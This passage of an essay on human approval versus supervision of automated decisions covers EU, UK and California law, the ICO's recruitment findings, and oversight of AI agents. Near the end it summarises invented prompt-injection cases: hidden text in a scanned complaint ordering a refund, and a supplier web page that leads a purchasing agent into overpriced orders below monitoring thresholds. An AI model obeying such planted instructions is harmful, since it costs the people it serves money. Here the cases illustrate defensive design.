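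The court considered how much weight the bank gives the score, whereas the order test depends on when someone first relies on it. Both approaches prevent an institution from citing a late human act while ignoring what had already settled the matter. Suppose a bank refuses anyone below a certain score. It relies on the score when it applies that rule, before anyone has accepted the score, so the score fails the order test. If an officer instead reads the score alongside payslips and bank statements, she is still making up her mind, and the output to test is the refusal she eventually accepts.

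In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing call the court's factual premise questionable. They say credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors rather than decide on the score alone. They also object to reading the ruling as a rule for all predictive AI, since it doesn't cover a score that lenders treat as one factor among several.

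Their reading of the ruling's limits is sound, because the court's conclusion depended on the score playing a determining role. The point about contracts is weaker, because the German court had made a finding about what lenders did, and a contract records only what they promised to do. Even if a bank refuses almost every applicant with a very low score, that doesn't prove the score decided the refusals. A careful officer who looked at the whole file might also refuse nearly all of them, if the score is accurate. To tell the two explanations apart, an inspector would have to examine the cases in which the rest of the file pointed the other way and see whether the bank ever departed from the score.

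*To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a Verfassungsblog commentary, welcomes the ruling but identifies a practical problem. The same score could be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone and mere information at a bank that weighs other evidence. An agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how a bank, landlord or employer will use the score. The commentary credits the researchers Binns and Veale with this point about timing. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. American law takes a similar approach to disclosure by requiring agencies to give people their scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

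The order test avoids this problem only because an inspector runs it afterwards, when the uses are known. To be sure of passing, a bank has to decide in advance what its staff may do with a score before an officer has looked at the case.

### Silence, batches and samples

Some systems record an approval when nobody has done anything. Suppose the bank's software marks a letter "approved" at five o'clock unless the officer objects. An inspector would find that a timer triggered the approval. The letter may still have authority, because the bank can decide beforehand that letters without objections may go out, much as Tan let the wing-spar program through once it had passed its automatic checks. But the authority then comes from the bank's rule, and the bank shouldn't say that a person approved the letter.

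An officer might object that she read the letter at four, agreed with it and saw no reason to press anything. Baum and Laux would give her some credit for watching, but a colleague on holiday would have been just as silent. An approval button would distinguish the two cases. If she presses it at four, she approves the letter before anyone relies on it, although it would have gone out at five anyway. The letter then passes the first five steps, but the sixth shows that her approval was unnecessary.

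Batch review is easier to accept. Suppose the bank holds the day's two hundred letters overnight and the officer releases them together in the morning. One click can approve them all if the batch is a fixed list of exact versions and she can remove any letter she doubts. A letter added after her click is not approved. Baum and Laux classify this kind of review as human-on-the-loop and call it "synchronous with latency". But if no letter goes out until she releases it, their own definition seems to make it human-in-the-loop. Whether the letters go out on a morning when she is absent matters more than the label.

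Now suppose she reads ten of the two hundred letters, finds no mistakes, and the system sends them all. If her task was only to check those ten, she approved ten, and the other 190 fail the test. If her task was to decide on the whole batch from a sample, she approved all two hundred, including the 190 she never opened. She does the same work in both cases, so the bank has to say beforehand whether her click approves the sample or the batch.

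A sample with no errors is also only limited evidence that the other letters are correct. If four of the two hundred letters are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss all four about 81 per cent of the time. Sampling works better for learning whether a system makes many errors than for protecting the people whose letters are wrong.

### Alerts and sorting

The problem in the 09:02 conversation can also arise in radiology, where speed may justify acting early. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to read brain scans for signs of stroke. At 10:20 the system sends an alert to the stroke team's phones, and the team starts to prepare the patient for treatment. The radiologist signs her report at 10:50. The patient's record will show a report by a qualified doctor, followed by treatment, but the team relied on the alert half an hour before she approved anything.

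The alert fails the test, though the hospital may have good reasons to send it. Minutes matter in a stroke, and preparing a patient is easier to undo than giving a drug. But the hospital cannot cite the radiologist's signature as the authority for what the team did before 10:50. It could instead state that an alert entitles the team to prepare but not to treat, which gives the alert itself limited authority. Or it could name a doctor on the stroke team who must look at the scan and accept the finding before anyone acts. Her acceptance at 10:22 would then be the relevant approval, and the radiologist's report would be a later check.

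The same test applies to doctors' preliminary reports. If a junior radiologist's overnight reading of an AI-marked scan goes to the ward as "preliminary" and a surgeon relies on it to operate, the inspector has to ask whether the junior doctor had the right to approve it for that use. A senior colleague's signature the next morning comes too late to authorize it. In Baum and Laux's simpler example of breast cancer screening, the AI system flags likely abnormalities, and a radiologist considers the image and the patient's history before deciding on follow-up tests. As long as the flags go only to her, nobody else can rely on them before she decides.

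Alerts can also change the order in which scans reach the radiologist. When a system sorts cases, the hardest ones to find are those that no person ever sees. Suppose a bank receives a thousand loan applications. Its system refuses six hundred by itself and passes four hundred to an officer, who approves or rejects a draft decision for each. An inspector who starts from the officer's log will find four hundred properly recorded decisions but none of the system's six hundred refusals, because no one approved them.

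The remedy is to start from the applications the bank received. If the system stopped an application before it reached the officer, the output to test is that decision, which the bank relied on when it closed the file. Verfassungsblog describes a common case in which a lender weighs several factors for most applicants but automatically refuses those below a threshold score. The lender can truthfully say that it doesn't decide on the score alone, even though it refuses everyone below the threshold on that basis.

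Milder sorting is harder to judge. If the system only puts some applications at the top of the officer's pile, she relies on its ranking when she picks up the first file, and nobody has approved that ranking. Strictly, this fails the test, but so would almost any software that orders a list, and an inspector who reported every instance would make the serious ones hard to find. A sensible limit is to apply the CJEU's standard and count only sorting that plays a determining role for the person concerned. Being last in a pile that the officer never finishes amounts to a refusal, whereas being second on a quiet day makes little difference.

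### What the record must hold

An inspector can run the test only if someone kept the right records. Papantoniou and Hilton make it a design principle that others can reconstruct every released decision. Their system would store the data and tools it used, their versions and settings, the rules it applied, the checks and failures, and any human decisions. They have tested the design on paper, with an invented task in which two sets of map data use different coordinate systems, so their work does not yet show how complete such records would be in daily use.

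Their list covers the steps that lead to a release. The order test also requires information about what people did with the output afterwards and what would have happened without the approver.

| What the record must hold | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the output, including withdrawn ones | An edited letter inherits the approval of an earlier text |
| Who could see each version, and from when | Nobody notices that branch staff saw a "preliminary" score |
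| The first known act of reliance, including conversations | The date of the letter hides what the customer heard earlier |
| Who approved, with what authority, and by what act | A timer, a borrowed password or a typed name passes for an approval |
| Times from clocks that agree | Two events a minute apart appear in the wrong order |
| What the system does if nobody answers | A veto window looks like a required approval |
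| Every case that came in, including those no person saw | Automatic refusals disappear from the count |

Reliance is the hardest of these to record. Software can record when a score appears on a screen, but there is no record of what the employee told the customer unless he writes it down, and he has little reason to if the remark broke a rule. Without such a note, the bank can compare the times of approval and release. If the approval came first, nobody could have relied on the released score before it was approved. If the approval came later, someone could have acted too early, and the inspector has to ask the staff and the customer whether anyone did.

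Keeping withdrawn versions available can conflict with preventing people from relying on them. Wingate and Neals took their drafts off the public docket so that nobody would cite them, and their clerks' offices kept copies. Wingate's draft is also an exhibit to a later motion in the case, so readers can still find the text the newspapers quoted, though not in its original place on the docket. Courts could serve both purposes by leaving the old order on the docket, with "withdrawn" across every page and a record of when it appeared and when the judge withdrew it.

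## The view that approval counts only if the person used judgment

An approval can pass the order test even if the person gave the output no thought. Suppose the credit officer approves a refusal letter two seconds after it appears on her screen, and the bank sends it the next morning. Her approval came before anyone relied on the letter, but nobody at the bank has considered whether to lend to this applicant.

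On the judgment view, a click like this doesn't count. The argument usually starts from the applicant, who may lose a house because of the refusal. Even if the refusal is correct, the bank owes him a decision by someone who looked at his circumstances, could have decided otherwise and can explain why she didn't. The score treats him like other people with similar incomes and debts, but he may have a reason to be approved that they lack, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. If the only person in the process clicks without reading, nobody will weigh that reason. A better AI system might read the contract too, so the view can't rest on accuracy alone. It also rests on the idea that when a decision changes someone's life, a person should have to answer to him for it.

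In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. A 1995 European directive made this a more general right, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept as Article 22.

The applicant might reply that he would rather have an accurate machine than an attentive officer who gets more cases wrong. If human attention makes decisions worse, supporters of this view have to say how many extra wrong refusals they would accept to keep it. The law mostly leaves that question open, because it sets conditions for human involvement that don't depend on whether the involvement improves the results.

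### Three legal tests

Article 22, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A recital to the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Under a literal reading of "solely", a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each result. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds the bank even if the applicant never objects.

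Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions under Article 22, according to Rijo. Hennis (2026) stresses in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber had built its system itself and still owed people meaningful human involvement.

The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a parallel rule for the police. Both laws let a minister decide by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore decide for a whole category of cases what, on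 the judgment view, depends on how a person handled each one.

Neither law defines "meaningful". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to fill the gap with draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
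- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to use judgment on every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, which is close to the order test. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

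The guidance still seems to be a draft. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* says the consultation closed on 29 May 2026. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in the year, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until the guidance is final, firms know how the regulator reads Article 22A, but the details may change.

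California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, and businesses that use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027.

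| Element | EU: Article 22 and guidelines | UK: Article 22A and draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
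| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To make or change the decision |
| Timing | Must really influence the result | Before the decision applies to the person | Implied, because the reviewer makes or changes the decision |
| If nobody qualifies | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards | Allowed, with duties such as notice and, in many cases, an opt-out |

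The tests agree most closely on authority. An officer who must accept whatever the system recommends fails all three, however carefully she reads.

They differ more on what information the reviewer must consider. If the system never received the applicant's new job contract, an officer who checks only the data behind the score could meet the last item on the UK list without seeing the contract. California's wording covers the contract more clearly, because it is relevant to the decision even though the system didn't use it. The EU guidelines probably cover it too, but "all the relevant data" could mean everything in the bank's file or everything that bears on the loan.

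The consequences of failing differ even more. In the EU, a bank whose officer only clicks to approve needs the exception for contracts, legal authorisation or explicit consent. In the UK, the bank may usually automate the refusal openly if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

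UK law therefore entitles people to a considered decision only afterwards, and only if they ask for one. On the judgment view this is second best, because the applicant has to know about the right and use it, perhaps after giving up on the house.

### Green, amber and red

The ICO has also looked at how employers apply these ideas when they hire. On 31 March 2026, it published a report on its work with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The tools scored candidates on how well they suited the job, and hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who would go through. Because a person made every selection, the employers concluded that they had meaningful human involvement.

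The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO report's chapter on this question, reports that managers with many applications to review seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

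In one of the chapter's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open the candidates' answers, and she has been trained to review every score. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

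Suppose the tool can't reject anyone until she clicks. On the structural view, she is in the loop for every candidate. On the judgment view, she is in the loop for the green candidates whose answers she weighs, but not for the red ones. For an amber candidate, it depends on whether she seriously considered that person's application. Two people could apply for the same job and receive different kinds of decision without being able to tell which kind they got.

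The reviewer also focuses on the wrong people if she is meant to protect candidates from the tool's mistakes. Someone will probably notice at the interview if the tool has marked a weak candidate green, but a strong candidate marked red loses the job, and the employer never learns of the mistake.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews each candidate's score, profile, answers and CV before deciding, which counts as meaningful involvement for all of them. Meaningful involvement can still be quick. A manager hiring a lorry driver can properly reject someone without a driving licence in ten seconds because she has checked the one fact that settles the matter, whereas the manager with the red candidates has checked only the colour.

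The study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers, who may not be typical, are too few to give a reliable national rate, and the ICO was applying its own reading of the law. Still, the employers knew they were talking to a regulator and had good reason to make their reviews look good. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely.

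### Why the people who design the scoring don't count

An employer might answer that people did use judgment, but earlier in the process. Managers and psychologists often help design the scoring, and the recruiter decides how much weight to give qualities such as adaptability. These choices may affect the outcome for a red candidate far more than the manager's glance does.

The ICO replies that design happens long before any decision about a real person, so it "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome". A psychologist who chose the weights in January couldn't have considered a candidate who applied in June. The candidate claims that someone should have used judgment about him, and her judgment about what the job needs doesn't meet that claim.

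Entering data doesn't count as judgment either. A clerk who types in a loan applicant's income is in the loop on the structural view, but under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision the system makes from that figure is still automated.

Under the guidance, some earlier choices do count. If a business decides which payment cards it will accept and software rejects the others, a person made the decision and the software only applied it. The card rule leaves nothing to evaluate, and whoever chose the cards knew exactly which payments the software would turn away. A hiring score is different because nobody who chose its weights could have predicted how they would combine for one candidate.

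Suppose a bank instructs its system to refuse everyone who scores below 500. A person set the cut-off, which is a simple rule, but the score comes from an evaluation of each applicant. The refusal should therefore count as automated, which fits the SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be the decision when it plays a determining role. Otherwise a bank could turn any automated decision into a human one by having a manager choose the cut-off.

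### A tax letter with no decision behind it

An Australian court has gone further and asked whether a decision exists at all if nobody thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed a large tax debt with interest. The tax office sent him a letter, dated December 2014, saying it would accept about 839,000 Australian dollars, including the interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office later pursued him for interest and told him the letter had been a mistake. An officer had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer had generated the text. The technology was far simpler than AI, but the legal problem is the same.

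Two of the three judges ruled against the taxpayer. In their view, a decision normally needs both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter looked like the outward act, but the officer had not reached any conclusion about cancelling the interest. There was therefore no decision that the taxpayer could hold the tax office to.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies work, since automated systems already decide many matters without human thought. He also objected that officials could disown an apparent decision by saying their thoughts had been different. He thought the circumstances should determine whether the tax office had made a decision, and he concluded that it had.

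Under the majority's test, a fully automated system would never make a decision. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. The tax office had no such rule for a letter that contradicted what its officer intended.

In *Pintarich*, the majority made thought essential to a decision, which seems to support the judgment view. But the person who relied on the letter lost because nobody had thought about it. The missing judgment helped the institution, whereas under data protection law it counts against the institution, which needs an exception or has to offer safeguards.

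The judgment view is much more convincing if using judgment is a duty owed to the person affected rather than a condition for a decision to exist. Suppose the bank's officer approves a loan without reading the file, and the applicant then signs a contract for a house. The bank should not be able to withdraw the loan because its own officer was careless. A sensible version of the view would hold the bank to a careless approval but let the applicant challenge a careless refusal and demand that someone consider his case properly. The officer's click would still give the letter authority in both cases, as it does on the structural view.

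### The EU's proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may make it easier for companies to decide without a person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that included a new version of Article 22. The current article begins with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the new version would have set out when companies may make them.

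The largest practical change concerned contracts. A company may already automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract with the person. A bank that employs credit officers has trouble claiming necessity, because an officer could decide the case instead. The Commission wanted automation to qualify even if a person could make the decision. The accompanying recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), stated this explicitly.

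EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), were less hostile, but in a joint statement they asked lawmakers to clarify the new wording. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

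The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped the idea and then partly revived it. Its draft of 20 February 2026 deleted both the amendment and the recital, which would have left Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft in April kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the right of the person affected, according to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the draft also restored the recital on contracts, the part of the Commission's plan that mattered most to the bank. Under that recital, a company would not have to show that only automation could do the job.

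On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament. Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and talks can't begin until it does (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). It will probably decide in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but not Article 22, so the April note indicates the Council's thinking but doesn't prove its final wording. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

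These drafts would change how often a bank has to meet the standard for meaningful involvement, but none would lower the standard itself. The Commission's version replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so an applicant whose refusal fell under the contract exception could still ask for a person to intervene, give his side and contest the result. Banks might also describe their decisions more honestly, because a bank that is allowed to automate refusals has less reason to employ someone just to click. But more applicants would have to ask before a person considered their case.

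### Whether anyone can observe judgment

The main practical objection to this view is that other people can't observe whether someone used judgment, which is also one reason the structural view leaves attention out. If the officer spends two minutes on a letter, she might be weighing the applicant's debts or thinking about something else. Only she knows which, and she has good reason to say she was paying attention.

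The objection is weaker than it seems, because courts routinely use evidence of what a person saw, said and did to decide whether they acted intentionally or knew about a danger. The legal tests for human involvement work in much the same way, relying mainly on conditions that an inspector can check. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful.

The easiest sign of judgment to measure is the time a person spends on each decision. An officer who accepts 200 letters an hour spends 18 seconds on each, on average. She may have time to read the letter, but not to compare the applicant's payslips with his bank statements as well. A longer time is weaker evidence of whether she checked them, since she may have been on the phone with the file open.

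The inspector can also check what information she had. If her screen showed only the score and the draft letter, she could not have discovered that the applicant repaid a debt last year, however long she looked. If the whole file was available, the software may have recorded which documents she opened. In the red, amber and green case, a record of whose answers the manager opened would do much to show which candidates she considered.

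Authority is harder to establish, because the officer may be formally allowed to reject any draft but discouraged from doing so in practice. The bank might require her to explain each rejection in writing but not each acceptance, or her manager might question every rejection and praise her for clearing the queue. An inspector should therefore ask what happened the last time someone disagreed with the system.

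Finally, the inspector can check whether the officer ever changes the outcome. If she never does, she may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be right every time. As with lenders that nearly always follow a credit score, the inspector can examine the cases in which the file contradicted the draft. If the bank's own records show that the applicant had repaid a debt, and the officer still accepted a refusal based on that debt, then either she didn't check the records or checking them didn't affect her decision.

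This evidence can show that judgment was impossible, or sometimes that it was unlikely, but it can rarely prove that judgment took place. A bank could also imitate the signs of judgment, for example by disabling the "accept" button for a minute. Every approval would then appear to have taken time, even if the officer spent that minute answering emails instead of reading the file.

So the burden of proof matters. An applicant who must prove that the officer didn't think will nearly always lose, because the bank holds the records. The ICO in effect puts the burden on the employer, since it criticised employers for failing to demonstrate how they prevented overreliance on scores. That seems fair, because the firm designs the process and decides what to record. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must, if an applicant asks, explain the procedure and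 principles it actually applied in an automated decision. If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to put that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

It is harder to say how much judgment is enough. The officer can check whether the applicant repaid a debt, but she probably can't check whether the system gives too much weight to how often he has moved house. The ICO accepts that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully. The officer might meet every item on the ICO's list, with proper training and access to the whole file, and still defer to the score on the point that decides the case. California requires her to know how to interpret the output, but that could mean knowing only that a low score indicates a high risk. Even if she can't assess the score, she can still ask whether the rest of the file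 gives a reason to depart from it.

Real consideration also takes much longer. At ten minutes a letter, two hundred letters take more than 33 hours, so work that one officer now clicks through in an hour would keep four people busy for a full day. The bank could reduce this time by letting the system approve good applications by itself and having officers consider only the possible refusals. The red candidates in the ICO's case study needed the same consideration from a person, since they were the ones a careless click could harm.

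## The view that supervising the system protects people better

An officer who gives every letter ten minutes of thought has little time for anything else, and people who favour supervision think the bank is making poor use of her time. They would let the letters go out automatically and have her watch the system instead. She would track how many applicants it refuses and why, look into anything odd, and have the power to stop the system, correct its letters or change its limits.

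On this view, an approver is under pressure to keep letters moving, because each letter waits for her and her manager notices when the queue grows. The process runs without waiting for an overseer, so she can spend an afternoon investigating one suspicion. She may also see faults that no single letter reveals. Suppose the system starts reading a new style of payslip as "no income". Each refusal looks reasonable to an officer who sees only the draft, but an overseer can see that refusals doubled on Tuesday. She can then fix the cause, whereas an approver has to catch each wrong letter separately.

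### What makes someone an overseer

Baum and Laux distinguish a human overseer from a person in or on the loop. Under their Definition 3, a person is a human overseer of a decision process if and only if she is systematically prepared to monitor it consciously and to intervene when necessary, is in a position to do both, and thereby substantially reduces the risks that the AI creates. This excludes an employee who has a stop button but no training, and a trained analyst who isn't allowed to stop anything. The word "substantially" is imprecise, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

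Baum and Laux conclude that overseeing always means being on the loop (supervising the system rather than approving each output), so requiring an officer to approve every letter does not make her an overseer. They add that well-run supervision may protect people better than approval given without real review.

That is probably true, but it compares good supervision with bad approval. Supervision can also be bad, and Baum and Laux explain why it may be the harder job. Drawing on Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", they note that someone on the loop has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part. They also describe a doctor who supervises a warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has learned to recognise danger partly through the system's predictions, so she may overlook the same patients it does. A fair comparison would match a careful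 approver with a prepared overseer, and the question of which protects people better can't be settled by definition.

### During operation, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which an overseer can act. During operation, she watches the system and can stop a letter before it takes effect. This is the only time she can help the applicant whose letter is about to go out. After the system has run, she reviews logs or results and changes how it handles later cases. Before it runs, she sets limits on what it may do, and she revises them when she sees how they work.

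Setting limits on an AI system can protect people even when nobody is paying attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the invented example of a tax office that handles complaints with three AI agents. A citizen attaches a scanned page with hidden text ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent summarises the page faithfully, the second turns the summary into a request, and the third is able to make payments. If an agent can pass on only the powers it holds itself, and the second agent has no power to make payments, the refund fails regardless of the hidden text. A person who approved refunds one at a time might have seen only a summary recommending payment.

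Such limits can fail because someone has to choose them before knowing the case. A rule that caps refunds at 5,000 rupees does not stop a refund of 4,000 to the wrong person.

### When the approver is also the overseer

A bank can have the same officer decide individual cases and supervise the AI system. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend something close to this for bank loans. Their loan officer makes the final decision on each application, controls when the bank uses the system, and can pause it if she finds systematic bias.

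Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but expect a conflict. If the officer reports that the system has been misreading payslips for a month, she is also reporting that she accepted a month of wrong refusals. Handling every case makes her familiar with the system, but it can take away the distance she needs to criticise it.

Baum and Laux offer two remedies. The bank can add a layer, so that someone who approves no letters reviews the overall pattern and someone else checks that the bank follows the rules. Or it can build disagreement into the officer's work by showing her where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark. They don't think either remedy removes the conflict. The first seems more dependable because it doesn't rely on the officer to find fault with herself.

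### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, puts supervision at the centre of its rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

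- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to take part in each decision. A bank could send refusals automatically and still comply with Article 14 if its overseers had these abilities, though it would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the data protection regulation. An officer who must approve every letter but doesn't understand the system would not satisfy Article 14. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, also calls for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override.

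Baum and Laux think Article 14 is the better rule because Article 22, as worded, depends only on whether a human was present. The wording can be read that way, but under the data protection authorities' guidelines a reviewer with no real influence already doesn't count, so the gap between the two rules is narrower in practice. Article 14 also doesn't separate the roles as sharply as Baum and Laux do. Its warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers.

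Although the law is built on supervision, one paragraph of Article 14 requires approval when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where a mistaken match could immediately lead to someone being wronged. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law may lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

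Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, after a process that began with a Commission proposal in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from:

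- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment, as the National Law Review notes, and
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

If a private bank puts its lending system into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

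### Ten reviewers or two

Supporters of supervision also argue that approval cannot keep up with the volume of outputs. Suppose the bank's system produces 1,200 outputs a day and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing them all takes 80 hours, so the bank needs ten reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. If it employs only two, they have 48 seconds for each output. If they take the full four minutes, they can review only 240, and the other 960 must wait or go out unreviewed. If the volume doubles, the bank needs twenty reviewers, but it probably doesn't need twice as many people to watch the refusal rate.

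This arithmetic shows how much staff time approval takes, but it doesn't show that two overseers would protect applicants as well as ten reviewers. That depends on the kind of error. If the payslip fault makes 48 of the day's outputs wrong, a random sample of 240 will contain about ten of them, and two overseers would probably notice the pattern and stop the system. But if 12 outputs are wrong for unrelated reasons, the same sample will contain two or three of them, with no pattern to find. The rest will reach applicants, whereas ten reviewers would at least have looked at all 12.

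Because one model handles every case, an AI system is prone to repeating the same error across many of them. Darapaneni and colleagues compare a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that repeats the mistake in every order the page influences. This favours supervising the system. However, a bank that decides 1,200 applications a day could also afford ten reviewers, so for lending the capacity argument is mostly about money. The argument is much stronger for a system with millions of outputs a day, because no employer could hire enough people to review them.

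### Hundreds of actions in one task

Human approval is even harder to carry out with AI agents, because one task may contain hundreds of actions. If an agent takes 300 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, she spends two and a half hours checking a single task, perhaps longer than doing it herself. Darapaneni and colleagues write that approving each action is "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans, acts and remembers across a long task.

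A developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every action, but then the agent no longer works by itself. A person who approves actions one at a time may also miss an attack made up of ordinary steps. Darapaneni and colleagues describe one in which an agent looks up an employee, reads a payroll record and changes a bank account. Someone who sees each request separately might accept all three.

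But supervising an agent is difficult for a related reason. The overseer needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and some bad actions don't look unusual. In another of the book's invented examples, a manufacturer lets an agent order supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent follows it. Before the monthly review, the agent places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price, all within the limit.

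### What practitioners expect

Many people who build or use these systems expect supervision to replace approval over time. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included banking, defence, aviation and government. Normally, a person reviewed outputs before anyone acted on them. Practitioners widely expected to move to on-the-loop supervision as their confidence grew, but few organisations had done so. Several interviewees also said the burden of checking was growing faster than people's capacity to review.

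An engineer who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies thought people should "always be in the loop at the start", and that firms could then "incrementally release the human". Others could not remove the human, however confident they became in their systems. One bank requires a person in the loop for every AI system, and a defence practitioner said that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions.

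The interviews are good evidence of where the industry expects to go, but they don't show that supervising the system makes people safer. Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety rather than to represent the industry, and asked about expectations and practice without measuring harm. Engineers can also trust a system before they have tested it enough. The same engineer described colleagues who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the five-million-dollar vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and a fail-safe limit they had set in advance shut it down.

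Moving people from approving individual decisions to supervising the system may also weaken oversight later on. An interviewee at a bank said that employees who hand their thinking to AI become unable to evaluate what it produces. An officer who has judged loan files for ten years may make an excellent overseer, but a successor who has only watched a dashboard may not recognize a wrong refusal.

### When the correction comes too late

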